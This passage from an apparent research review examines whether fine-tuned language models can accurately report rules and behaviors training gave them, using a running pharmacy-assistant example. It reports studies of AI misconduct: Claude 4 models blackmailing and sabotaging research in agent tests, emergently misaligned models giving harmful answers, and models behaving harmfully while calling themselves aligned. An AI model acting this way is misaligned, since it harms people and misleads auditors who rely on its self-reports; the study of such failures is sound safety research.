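If an outside reader can recover a model's behavior as well as the adapter can, the adapter's success is weaker evidence that the model knows anything about itself. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, compared the two. They collected 213 fine-tuned models that other people had published and measured whether each had become safer or riskier than its base model in 13 categories, such as fraud and hate speech. Many of these changes were probably side effects that nobody intended. The researchers then trained adapters to report the changes, and trained a probe (a small classifier) to read them from the model's activations. The table shows an average of accuracy and macro-F1 (a score that counts rare answers as heavily as common ones), in percent:

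| Source of the answer | New models, familiar categories | Familiar models, new categories | New models, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, unaided | 12.9 | 14.6 | 14.9 |
| Always the most common answer | 39.5 | 30.4 | 33.7 |
| Probe | 48.5 | 54.1 | 36.8 |
| Standard introspection adapter | 51.9 | 49.4 | 35.3 |
| Modified adapter | 52.1 | 52.3 | 41.3 |

The modified adapter processes the fine-tuning's effect on each layer separately from the base model's output. The unaided models did worse than random guessing, which would have scored about 25. The probe did about as well as the standard adapter, so the activations contain the information, but someone can extract it without having the model describe itself. When both the models and the categories were new, the standard adapter barely beat always giving the most common answer, and on accuracy alone it did worse. Yoshida and colleagues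 point out that an adapter, unlike a probe, can describe a change in words, and its written reports were much better than those of the unaided models.

To see where the answers came from, they took pairs of models that had changed in opposite directions and copied activations from one into the other just before the word "safer" or "riskier". The answer shifted most when they copied the outputs of the base model's own weights in the late layers, and less when they copied the adapters' outputs. This fits the idea that existing parts of the model produce much of the answer, but it isn't conclusive because the introspection adapter had already affected what reached those layers.

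*W2T* (2026) reports that a separate network can also recover properties of the training data from a LoRA adapter's weights alone. However, this seems to require a network trained for the task. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a general-purpose model read a one-page summary of the weight changes and detected none of 48 adapters with a hidden behavior, although it detected 41 from a comparison of outputs. Any training that changes behavior has to leave traces somewhere, so finding traces of a rule in the weights is little evidence of whether the model can state it.

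### Whether training can create the ability

Singh and colleagues argue that fine-tuning may install a mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general ability, an objection to this whole line of research. Hahami, Sinha and Jain's *Introspection Fine-Tuning* (2026) may be an example. They added a vector representing a concept to a model's activations while it read one of ten sentences, then trained it to identify that sentence. The smallest model, with a billion parameters, improved from 9.6% accuracy, about chance, to 60.6%.

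Hahami and colleagues interpret this as unlocking an existing capacity, partly because the model also improved at a task it hadn't trained on, judging which of two sentences had the stronger alteration. But its score on that task rose from 30.2% to only 52.2%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Since the model was also at chance on the trained task before training, these results give little reason to think it already had the ability. The experiment also concerns a momentary disturbance in the activations, not a rule learned from examples, so it is more relevant to the general claim about training than to the pharmacy's student.

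*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that trained reports depend on the model's own behavior. The researchers trained models to explain which parts of an input had affected their answers, using explanations that were correct for an earlier version of the model or for a similar model. The trained models' explanations often matched their own current behavior better than the behavior described in the training explanations. If the models had only been imitating those explanations, the second match would have been better. The effect depended on the training explanations staying fairly close to the model's current behavior.

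If models explained themselves better than other models could explain them, that would be further evidence for this view, but the results conflict. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* found such an advantage, though models often had to learn the skill through fine-tuning. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found no consistent advantage when Llama and Qwen models explained each other, and concluded that the explainer's general ability mattered at least as much as whether it was explaining itself. Singh and colleagues note that a model may explain itself better simply because it already works with its own internal representations, which another model would first have to learn to interpret. Shenoy and colleagues leave open whether their adapters produce introspection in the strict sense.

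On balance, training on examples seems to leave information about the behavior in a form close to words, and the adapter's training supplies much of the ability to report it. This is a weaker conclusion than Shenoy and colleagues draw, because a model can hold information without being able to state it. The distinction matters for what examples alone can teach, since the adapter trained on hundreds of correct descriptions of other rules.

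### False reports

The adapter's main practical weakness is inaccuracy. When Shenoy and colleagues attached it to models without specially trained behavior, it often falsely reported behaviors from its own training set. The problem was worst on the original base model, where many reports were false in this way.

The choice of training copies also affects what the adapter reports. When the researchers included the group with harmless roles, such as a safety-focused medical expert, the adapter correctly described AuditBench's misaligned models 25.6% of the time on average, down from 40.5%. They suspect that so many harmless examples made it less inclined to report anything harmful. An adapter thus starts with a baseline guess that depends on the behaviors it has seen.

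Narrower questions may help. In a separate experiment, Shenoy and colleagues added yes-or-no questions to the training, including some about whether the model had a particular behavior. The adapter then answered that kind of question correctly more than 90% of the time. An auditor who already suspects that the pharmacy's student refuses all doses could ask it whether it does, then check the answer with a question about ibuprofen.

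The pharmacy would need an adapter made for its student's base model, and making one requires first training many other copies of that model with known rules. Its staff should then attach the adapter to the untrained base model and to a few copies that follow different rules. If those models also report that they refuse to give doses for prescription medicines, the statement probably comes from the adapter, not the student.

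## Whether the examples point to a single rule

An introspection adapter can at best report the rule a model has learned, which may differ from the rule its developers wrote if the training examples fit both. The argument that this can always happen has four steps:

1. Any finite set of examples fits more than one rule.
2. Training adjusts the model's answers to the training prompts, so it settles the model's behavior only on those prompts and on others that the model treats as similar.
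3. On all other prompts, something besides the examples decides what the model does.
4. The examples may therefore fit several rules equally well, and the question of which rule lies behind them may have no unique answer.

Suppose customers could ask only 20 kinds of question, and the training data show for 15 of them whether the assistant gives a dose or refuses. For each of the other five, the rule could be to give a dose or to refuse, so 2⁵ = 32 rules fit the data. Real customers can ask far more than 20 kinds of question.

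Kutasov and colleagues describe a case where the second and third steps mattered. Nearly all the data used to train Claude 4 models to be harmless consisted of ordinary chats without tools. This had been enough for chat assistants, but the models sometimes resorted to blackmail when tested as agents. The researchers think the models fell back on expectations from their original training text, including science fiction about AI. In one test, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

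### Grue and quus

The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated the first step with an invented color word in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Something is "grue" if it was examined before a certain date and is green, or if it was not and is blue. Every green emerald examined before that date is therefore also grue. The two descriptions fit the evidence equally well but imply different colors for emeralds first examined later. In the same way, the pharmacy's student might follow the rule "refuse doses for prescription medicines until 2030, then give them", and no answer written before 2030 would count against it.

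Saul Kripke used a similar example in a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had written that "no course of action could be determined by a rule", because any course of action can be made to fit the rule. In Verheggen's summary in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, a skeptic asks a person who has only ever added numbers below 57 how they know that by "+" they meant addition and not "quaddition". Quaddition gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 in all other cases, so if they meant quaddition, 68 + 57 is 5.

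Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, sets out the argument in two premises. The first is that no fact about the person, such as their past usage, determines that they meant addition by "+". The second is that without such a fact, it isn't true that they meant addition. One reply is that the person would have answered 125 if anyone had asked. Kripke objects that people are also disposed to make mistakes, so what they would have answered doesn't determine what they meant.

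That reply works well for a language model's learned rule, because an experimenter can ask the student about ibuprofen and see what it does. Defining the learned rule with a preference for simplicity resembles James Shaw's answer to Kripke, which Verheggen also summarizes. Shaw argues that "+" meant addition because addition is the most regular continuation of past use. But Kripke's objection still applies to the source policy. If the student refuses to give an ibuprofen dose, we can't tell from its behavior whether it is misapplying the pharmacy's rule or correctly applying a broader one.

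### Four rules behind the same refusals

Suppose the training data contained only refusals, all to customers who asked how much warfarin, insulin or morphine to take. These refusals fit the pharmacy's rule. They also fit "refuse all dose questions", "refuse when no clinician is involved" and "refuse when harm is likely", because the customers were asking for themselves and a wrong dose of any of these medicines is dangerous. Another thousand refusals of the same kind would fit all four rules too. To separate them, the pharmacy needs prompts on which they disagree:

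| Added prompt | All dose questions | No clinician involved | Harm likely | Pharmacy's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer asks how much ibuprofen to take for a headache | Refuse | Refuse | Answer | Answer |
| A nurse asks how much more morphine to give a patient who is already hard to wake | Refuse | Answer | Refuse | Refuse |
| A customer asks how much of a mild prescription skin cream to use | Refuse | Refuse | Answer | Refuse |

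The ibuprofen and morphine prompts are enough to tell the three alternatives apart, but the skin cream prompt is needed to distinguish "refuse when harm is likely" from the pharmacy's own rule.

Since each prompt has two possible outcomes, k prompts can separate at most 2ᵏ rules. Thinking of the rival rules is harder, because researchers can't deliberately add a prompt to exclude a rule they haven't thought of. Even after testing altered strings, Sherburn and colleagues could not exclude a rule such as "contains the word 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", where the second word is made up.

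Some features also tend to occur together, so the examples need to include cases where one varies without the other. In the United States, customers can buy 200 mg ibuprofen tablets without a prescription but need one for 800 mg tablets. If the student is trained on answers that give a dose for the weaker tablets and a referral for the stronger ones, a list of forbidden drug names can't explain both answers.

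### Learning from compliant answers only

Examples-only training never shows the student an answer marked as a violation. Learning theorists call this learning from positive examples, and E. Mark Gold proved the classic result about it in 1967. In Gold's setting, a language is any set of strings. The learner receives strings from the set one at a time, in any order, and every string eventually appears. After each string, the learner guesses which set they come from. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes.

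*On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) recounts that a learner can identify the correct set from examples when every candidate set is finite. It can't always do so when the candidates include every finite set and at least one infinite set, unless it also gets negative examples (strings labeled as outside the set).

This is because a presenter can start by repeating one string until the learner guesses the set that contains only that string. The learner has to guess this eventually, because it might be the right answer. The presenter then adds a second string and repeats the two until the learner guesses the pair, and continues in this way through an infinite set. The learner never settles, even though the presenter has been showing it the infinite set. A learner that settled on the infinite set early would be wrong whenever the true set was one of the finite ones.

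A set of refusals contains only examples of questions to refuse. If a model infers too broad a rule from them, such as refusing every question about doses, more refusals can't correct it, because they fit the broad rule too. The models that Jin and colleagues trained on a fixed refusal had no harmless requests in their data to prevent this error.

Gold's result depends on which rules are candidates. Dana Angluin later showed that positive examples are enough exactly when each candidate set has a finite group of members that no narrower candidate fully contains. Among the four rules in the table, "refuse all dose questions" meets this condition, since only that rule would refuse both the customer who asks about ibuprofen and the nurse who asks about morphine.

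According to *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), a learner can eventually identify the correct rule from any finite list of candidates, but this may take a long time. If the candidates are "all strings" and "strings of even length", a million even-length strings still don't rule out "all strings".

*Language Generation in the Limit* shows that producing new valid strings is easier than identifying the language. A learner can eventually generate such strings for any countable collection of infinite languages, including those where identification is impossible. Intuitively, it can produce only strings that belong to the narrower candidate languages. Similarly, a student that sends every dose question to the pharmacist never breaks the ban on prescription doses, but it doesn't need to know where the ban ends. Compliance alone is therefore poor evidence that a model has identified its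 policy.

Johnson (2004) discusses the use of Gold's theorem in debates over how children learn language and notes that views differ about what it shows. The theorem also sets a harsh standard for a language model, because the learner has to succeed however unhelpfully the presenter orders the strings.

The pharmacy's 5,000 answers also include negative examples if they contain both help and refusals. An answer that gives an ibuprofen dose is a negative example for the refusal rule, because it shows that the rule doesn't cover that question. But the answers give only positive examples of phrasing. If every refusal mentions "our pharmacist", no example shows whether "your doctor" would also have been acceptable.

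### What a missing example can reveal

If the examples are a random sample of what the true rule allows, the learner can also draw conclusions from what is missing. The cognitive scientists Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths call this the size principle. For a rule h that allows |h| equally likely answers, and n independent examples that all fit it, Bayes' rule gives

P(h | examples) ∝ P(h) × (1/|h|)ⁿ

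Here P(h) is how plausible the rule was before the examples. Suppose one rule allows 100 answers, another allows those and 100 more, and ten examples fit both. The examples favor the narrower rule by

(1/100)¹⁰ ÷ (1/200)¹⁰ = 2¹⁰ = 1,024

If the wider rule were true, all ten examples would have landed by coincidence in the half of its answers that the narrower rule also allows. A learner that initially considered the wider rule 100 times as likely as the narrower one would now consider the narrower one about ten times as likely.

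The calculation fails if someone chose the examples without regard to the rule. Suppose the pharmacy's staff took their questions from a list of prescription medicines because it was the list they had, and ibuprofen is missing only because it wasn't on that list. They would have asked the same questions if the policy had been to refuse all doses, and the teacher would have given the same refusals. Both rules then predict the data equally well, so the ratio is 1 for ten examples or ten thousand.

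Fine-tuning on the answers alone doesn't reward the student for predicting which questions the staff would ask, so the student has no obvious reason to treat a missing question as evidence. It does reward the student for predicting the answers, and the probabilities of all possible answers to a question add up to 1. If 1,000 refusals all name the pharmacist, a student that named a doctor half the time would assign those refusals a probability of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and training would move it sharply away from naming a doctor. The size principle should therefore affect how the student words its refusals more than which questions it refuses.

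This can also make the teacher's habits look like policy. If the teacher happened to begin every refusal with "Thanks for asking", the student would learn that phrase as firmly as the referral and might list it among its rules.

Seeing both helpful answers and refusals helps narrow down the possible rules, however the staff chose their questions. A single answer that gives a customer an ibuprofen dose contradicts both "refuse all dose questions" and "refuse when no clinician is involved". The most informative examples are close to the boundary between help and refusal. A helpful answer about opening hours is far from it and fits all four rules.

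### Reasons that bare answers leave out

Giving reasons in the answers can also narrow down which rules fit the examples. The 2026 experiment by Kutasov and colleagues compared training data containing a lot of ethical reasoning with data containing little. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant rejected an unethical way to reach its goal, such as sabotaging a competing AI. They then tested it on different scenarios, involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

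| Training data | Average misconduct rate |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Right action | 15% |
| Right action with better ethical reasoning | About 3% |

The assistant behaved correctly in both sets of transcripts, but the prompts for the second set included the added instruction about honesty and respect for rules. A similar difference appeared in some comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each set, so the number of transcripts doesn't explain it.

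Two of the published answers show what the instruction added. Without it, the assistant analyzes an urgent ship repair and notes that staff emails suggest sabotaging a rival system. With it, in another scenario, the assistant reasons that changing performance data would falsify records, and plans to object through proper channels. A student that sees only the action has to work out which feature of the situation made it right. For example, a decision not to sabotage a rival system fits both "don't sabotage rival systems" and "don't deceive people", but only the broader rule gives much guidance about blackmail.

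Demonstrations alone may have produced only a small gain because the model learned a rule too narrow for the test scenarios. But the experiment doesn't establish this, because the instruction may have improved the answers in other ways. The experiment also measured the models' conduct and didn't ask them to state a rule.

The researchers then tried different training data, in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Three million tokens of this data worked as well as 85 million tokens of the original scenarios, with a misconduct rate of about 1%. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it with the relevant section of Anthropic's constitution in its prompt. Without the rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19%, so most of the benefit depended on a step in which Claude had the policy's text.

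The pharmacy could do something similar by having the teacher add "because this medicine needs a prescription" to its refusals. The examples would then favor the pharmacy's rule over "refuse when harm is likely" without new prompts, but the answers would state part of the rule.

### Values that spread to other values

Training can also change behavior that has no obvious connection with the examples. Emergent misalignment is an extreme case, but Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, measured the effect for values that developers want, using 66 from Anthropic's constitution. One of these, giving substantive medical information "rather than deflecting entirely to a clinician", is almost the opposite of the pharmacy's policy.

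For 49 of the values, they compared versions of four base models, each version trained on a single value. One of their two training methods was context distillation, as in the pharmacy's case, with 5,000 answers per value. The other trained the model to prefer the answer that better fitted the value in each of 4,000 pairs per value.

The researchers tested the models on 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. If a is a model's average score for acting on some value before the training and a′ its score afterwards, the effect is

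G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises, and G = (a′ − a) / a if it falls

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 gives G = 0.5, because training closed half the remaining gap. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 gives −0.5.

Liu and colleagues then looked for ways to predict these effects before training. Comparing the values' descriptions barely helped, with a rank correlation of 0.05, which suggests that training on a value does not mainly affect values with similar descriptions. Comparing a model's internal activations on answers that supported or opposed each value gave a correlation of 0.45, against a ceiling of 0.89 for any measure of this kind. Comparing the text of such answers also worked much better than comparing descriptions, but less well than the best methods that used activations.

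Someone who reads only the pharmacy's one-sentence rule therefore can't easily predict what else the training will change. The student might refer legal questions to a lawyer more often, or become more cautious about topics unrelated to medicine. The rule it learned would then be broader than the policy, and an accurate statement of that rule would include tendencies the staff never considered. Liu and colleagues measured such side effects but did not test whether the models could describe them.

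Another experiment tested policies with several clauses by training a separate model on each of 64 sets of six values. It inserted a reply that violated one of those values into the conversation, as if the model had written it, and checked whether the model returned to its values. Models returned more often when the values in their set had more similar activations (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the values' descriptions again predicted little.

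### Policies that leave cases open

A long policy may not determine a single rule even for someone who has its text. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as social equity and business effectiveness, and gave them to twelve models from four companies. The models diverged strongly in more than 70,000 cases, with some favoring a value and others opposing it. Some of this divergence is expected because the companies have different policies and training data.

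For stronger evidence, Zhang and colleagues had three models judge whether answers complied with a single policy, OpenAI's published specification. The judges agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One judge accepted an answer that pushed back on the user's request, because the specification tells the assistant to act like a conscientious employee. Another considered the same answer a violation, because the user had only asked the model to transform text they had supplied.

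Examples can settle cases that the written policy leaves open. Suppose a customer has already taken the maximum daily amount of acetaminophen, which needs no prescription, and asks how many more tablets to take. The pharmacy's rule doesn't cover this. If the teacher consistently refuses such questions, the student can learn how to handle them, and might then state a condition that isn't in the policy. A grader with only the written rule would mark that condition as an error.

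### What the model already knows

The strongest reply to the four-step argument is that a language model has relevant knowledge before it sees the examples. It has read a great deal about pharmacies, prescriptions and professional caution, but nothing about medicines whose doses become public in 2030. In the formula for the size principle, P(h) reflects this knowledge and is tiny for bizarre rules. If the knowledge effectively reduces the candidates to a short list, positive examples can in principle identify the rule, even in Gold's demanding setting.

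In *Connecting the Dots*, GPT-3.5 often defined a function as x − 1, even though countless other formulas match x − 1 on every input in the training data and differ elsewhere, just as quaddition agrees with addition below 57. Different models may also narrow the candidate rules in similar ways. When Liu and colleagues compared which values each base model represented as similar, the patterns correlated at 0.84 on average.

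But prior knowledge also counts against the true rule when that rule is unusual. Suppose the student initially treats "refer all dose questions to a professional" as 1,000 times as plausible as the pharmacy's narrower rule. If the pharmacy's rule refuses half as many questions, a learner that applied the size principle would put the odds at about even after ten randomly drawn refusals. If the staff chose the questions without regard to the rule, the odds would stay at 1,000 to 1 no matter how many refusals the student saw. Answers that give ibuprofen doses would in principle correct the error, but a strong enough expectation can persist despite contrary data, as when GPT-3.5 mistook Ankara for Istanbul.

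The problem is worse when the true rule has an unexpected purpose. Suppose the pharmacy chain refuses to give doses for competitors' medicines, and every such medicine in the training data happens to need a prescription. The student would probably say that it withholds prescription doses for safety, and an auditor, expecting that rule, would probably accept the answer. Only questions about a competitor's over-the-counter ibuprofen, or about a prescription medicine the chain makes itself, would reveal the difference. The staff could add such questions to the training data because they know the real rule, but an auditor who has only the finished model would first have to suspect it.

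## Whether the statement comes from the training or from a guess

Suppose someone asks the pharmacy's student for its rule, and it correctly answers that it doesn't give doses for prescription medicines. It may have guessed this from general knowledge of pharmacies. Training may have taught it to refuse and, as a separate side effect, to describe itself as refusing. Or whatever makes the student refuse may also produce the description.

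To check whether the first student is guessing, the staff could train a second student on answers that follow the opposite rule, giving doses for prescription medicines and refusing them for all others. If the second student still states the pharmacy's rule, it is guessing, and the first student probably is too. If each student states the rule its training answers follow, the difference must come from the training. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* calls a self-description grounded if a different internal state would have led to a different description. A description can be accurate without being grounded, as when a model calls itself a transformer only because it was trained to.

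Plunkett and colleagues effectively ran this test on a large scale with their 500 random weights, and guessing couldn't explain GPT-4o's reports. But Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, point out that such experiments leave open what they call causal bypassing, where fine-tuning could change a model's self-description by some means other than the changed behavior. Betley and colleagues had raised the same possibility about their own results, which might reflect a direct causal link or merely "two different effects of the same training data".

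The difference matters if further training changes the student's behavior. A student that has only stored a fact about itself may go on repeating it, but if one cause produces both the refusals and the statement, they should change together. Researchers have looked for a common cause inside models, and have also changed models' behavior to see whether their reports about it change too.

### One direction in the activations

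Wang and colleagues propose a simple account of how training on choices could produce a correct self-description. They trained Gemma 3 12B on the risk, Locations and Functions tasks with an adapter on a single layer. They then measured what the adapter added to that layer's output by running the layer with and without the adapter and taking the difference. They did this at the last 20 tokens of a training example and of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar.

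The resulting 40 vectors make 780 pairs. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, −1 for opposite directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Its absolute value was close to 1 for almost every pair, so the adapter was adding nearly the same direction whatever the text was about, and fine-tuning had in effect produced a steering vector.

The researchers then tested whether the vector alone was enough. They extracted it in two ways, by taking the first principal component of 20 of the vectors (the direction that captures most of their variation) and by scaling each to length 1 and averaging them. They set its strength to the average amount the adapter had added in that direction. With this vector in place of the adapter, the model could still define 3x + 2, though less reliably. Vectors trained directly, without first training an adapter, did at least as well as the adapters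 on all three tasks.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already has a general-purpose representation of, say, risk, and that training finds a direction that activates it. This representation then leads the model both to pick gambles and to call itself a risk-taker. If so, the self-description isn't a guess, because removing the direction would remove both the behavior and the self-description.

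The model also would not need to examine itself. Singh and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an alteration makes an activation unusually large and an ordinary feature detector then raises the probability of the sentence "my activations were altered". They see no reason to call that introspection.

The risk task provides the strongest evidence that training activates an existing concept. When Wang and colleagues applied a logit lens to the vector from a model trained to play safe, the top ten words included "lowering", "cautious", "cautions", words for reduction in several other languages, and "clarinet". The vector for Tokyo gave only fragments with no visible connection to the city.

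For cities and functions, the obvious candidate for the vector is the activations for the real name minus those for the code name. The trained vectors barely resembled this difference, and they also differed considerably from one another when training began from other random starting points. Apparently, many directions can make a model name the right function, which fits poorly with the idea that training finds one existing concept.

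When the model had adapters on all its layers, it could not define 3x + 2 and almost never named the city. Wang and colleagues suspect that these larger adapters overfitted, capturing details of the training examples instead of the underlying pattern.

### From one word to a clause

Bozoukov and colleagues tried an even smaller adapter on the three behaviors that Betley and colleagues had studied. In a rank-1 adapter, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so what it adds to the layer's output is

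α (a · x) b

The number a · x depends on the input x, but the direction b is always the same. The adapter can add more or less of b and nothing else. The table shows the proportion of answers that the researchers classified as self-aware:

| Behavior | Rank-32 adapters on every layer | Rank-1 adapter on one layer | Directly trained steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
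| Insecure code | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Make Me Say, target "ring" | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Make Me Say, target "spring" | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The rank-1 adapter did as well as the full set on risk and code but somewhat worse on the word game. Bozoukov and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the game's greater complexity.

The researchers also compared the directions for risk and for code within one model. When they obtained both directions by the same method, the cosine similarity was between −0.01 and 0.02. The risk score stayed at 0.92 or higher after they removed everything the risk vector shared with the code vector. Each adapter made one topic more prominent, both in what the model did and in what it said about itself. The training doesn't seem to have switched on the model's general ability to describe itself.

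Adding the wrong vector gives a baseline. With the risk vector, the model gave the expected answers about its code only 18% to 22% of the time, and with the code vector, it gave the expected answers about risk roughly 10% of the time. The questions alone don't produce the answers, so the high scores with the right vector are not guesses.

But most of these questions, such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", need only a word or a number as an answer. A constant push toward risk is enough to answer that one, just as it is enough to choose the gamble. The pharmacy's rule is different because the student must refuse to give a dose for warfarin but give one for ibuprofen. A constant push toward caution would make it hesitant about both. If asked for its rule, it would say that it is careful about medicines and recommends a professional, which is also the baseline guess.

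A constant vector can still produce behavior that depends on a condition. Wang and colleagues trained one for the task where the model should gamble only if a trigger appears in the prompt, and added it at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger. On new examples, the model gambled almost exactly when it should.

Their tentative explanation involves attention, the mechanism by which a model gathers information from earlier text. At each token, the model computes a query that determines what that token picks up from the others. The vector may change the last token's query so that the token picks up something from the trigger that happens to favor risk. When the researchers restored the original queries in all layers, the trigger stopped working.

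If this is right, the model can follow the rule without representing "I gamble when the trigger is present". That could explain why it failed to report that its behavior depended on a trigger. The same might happen in the pharmacy's student. The original model can already tell which medicines need a prescription, so training only has to link that information to refusing, and the student may not be able to put that link into words. However, full adapters also failed to report the trigger, so the failure doesn't show that steering vectors in particular are too simple.

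A single vector consists of thousands of numbers and can also support more than a one-word answer. One such vector was enough for a model to define 3x + 2, which has two steps. Whether a model can state a rule may depend on whether it already has a concept that covers the whole rule. A student might quite easily state a clause built on "prescription medicine", which is such a concept. A clause that combines several conditions, such as refusing a mild painkiller to someone who has already taken the daily maximum, would be harder. This is a prediction from the steering-vector account, which researchers have tested only on much simpler behaviors.

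### Reports and choices that share a cause

Random preferences are harder to explain by a push toward a familiar concept, because an agent's five arbitrary weights don't match one. Atkinson and colleagues used random preferences to look for a common cause of choices and reports.

Their results before fine-tuning show why a control for guessing matters. At this stage, Qwen3 models with more than 0.6 billion parameters already reported the weights behind their choices better than chance. The researchers suspect that common sense guided both the choices and the reports, which would make the reports accurate as long as the choices were conventional. The reports and choices stopped agreeing once training had given the models arbitrary preferences.

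The 32-billion-parameter model learned to choose well long before it could report its weights. To find out what changed in between, Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter from one layer after another, starting from either end of the model, and measured how its choices and reports deteriorated. In the later version, which reported accurately, the effects appeared five to six layers earlier than in the version that only chose well. Continued training had apparently moved the preferences to earlier layers.

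Information in a language model passes from earlier layers to later ones. The researchers think that the model already has some mechanism for putting preferences into words, and that it can use the new preferences only if they are available early enough. To test this, they trained adapters on only some of the 40 layers of Qwen3-14B:

| Layers with adapters | Choices | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | Good | Inaccurate |
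| Only the first 10, 15 or 20 | Correlation with intended weights of at least 0.75 | Much more accurate |
| Only the later layers | Not the focus of the test | Unrelated to the choices, or opposite to them |

The models with fewer trainable layers gave better reports only when those layers were early, so the number of trainable weights doesn't explain the improvement. This may also help explain why Wang and colleagues could get a definition of 3x + 2 from an adapter on an early layer but not from adapters on every layer. If the pharmacy's staff want a student that can state its rule, they could try training only its early layers.

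Early storage makes a common cause possible but doesn't prove one exists. Atkinson and colleagues therefore built 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned a new character's preferences from the same data and chose equally well. One had started from a version that reported accurately and the other from a version that didn't, and after training the first still reported accurately and the second still didn't.

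They then estimated how much each part of the newly trained adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns had an average cosine similarity of 0.34 in the models with accurate reports, compared with 0.08 in the others. Contributions to reporting peaked at layer 38 in both groups. Contributions to choosing also peaked there in the models with accurate reports, but in the others they peaked at layer 49, probably too late to affect the reports.

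The researchers checked these estimates by switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task and testing the model on the other. The models with accurate reports needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. This is some of the best evidence against causal bypassing, because the same weights affected both the behavior and the description.

Similarity scores don't yet give an auditor a test for a single model. The two groups' scores overlapped, and across 100 characters within one model, similarity was only weakly related to accurate reporting (a correlation of 0.20). The researchers caution that a low score is not strong evidence of an inaccurate report, and that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right answer through a process unconnected to its choices. The rule studied, five weights that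 add up to a score, is also much simpler than a written policy.

When Atkinson and colleagues let the 32-billion-parameter model reason in writing before answering, its reports were fairly accurate throughout training, even at stages where its immediate answers were poor. They ran this test only once. The written reasoning may have helped because a model can use it to work through a few imaginary choices and infer its preferences from them. The pharmacy's student might do the same by asking itself about warfarin and ibuprofen before stating a rule, but an outside observer could learn as much by asking it those questions.

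### Changing a model's behavior and asking again

Researchers can also use emergent misalignment to test whether a model's reports about itself depend on its behavior. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. More training can reduce the harmful behavior, so researchers can make a model behave worse and then better, and ask it to describe itself each time.

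Vaugrante and colleagues did this in February 2026 with models trained on wrong trivia answers or insecure code. They asked for self-ratings in four ways. A model chose between two words such as "harmless" and "harmful", gave a number from 0 to 10, or rated its agreement with a statement about itself. In the fourth format, the prompt stated that harmless agents always answer in French and harmful agents in German, and the researchers noted which language the model used. These are the results for the full-size GPT-4.1, on a scale where 0 is harmless and 1 is harmful:

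| | Before training | After harmful training | After corrective training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia: measured harmfulness | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Trivia: self-rating | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Code: measured harmfulness | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Code: self-rating | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.08 |

The models' self-ratings rose and fell with their behavior, so they were neither fixed guesses nor standard phrases about AI assistants. The smaller models' ratings matched their behavior less closely. Of the three sizes trained on insecure code, GPT-4.1 mini was the most harmful (0.56) but rated itself the least harmful (0.24). A self-rating can therefore correctly indicate the direction in which a model has changed but still be a poor way to compare models.

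The experiment doesn't rule out causal bypassing, because each round of training could have changed the self-description directly. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on misaligned data may learn to call themselves misaligned without introspection.

### Harmful models that called themselves aligned

Two months later, an overlapping group of researchers found models whose reports and behavior came apart. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six sets of harmful data. They asked each model 350 questions designed to provoke harmful answers, ten times each, and kept the worst answer to each question. They also showed each model 150 pairs of descriptions, one of a cautious AI system and one of a harmful one, and asked which it resembled more. They later repeated the comparison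 with Llama 3.1 70B:

| Training data | Qwen: questions with a harmful answer | Qwen: chose the harmful description | Llama: chose the harmful description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 95% |
| Extreme sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 81% |
| Bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 76% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% | 1% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% | 10% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% | 14% |

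An auditor who relied on this question would have passed the Qwen models trained on security and legal advice, even though those models gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts at nearly every question.

Weckauff and colleagues also showed each model one of its own answers beside an invented answer of the opposite kind, and asked which it would be more likely to give. The Qwen model trained on financial advice picked its own answer 99% of the time when that answer was very harmful, but no more often than chance when it was harmless. The model trained on insecure code picked its own answer 97% of the time when it was harmless and 14% when it was very harmful. Each model chose the answer that fit how it described itself, rather than recognizing its own text.

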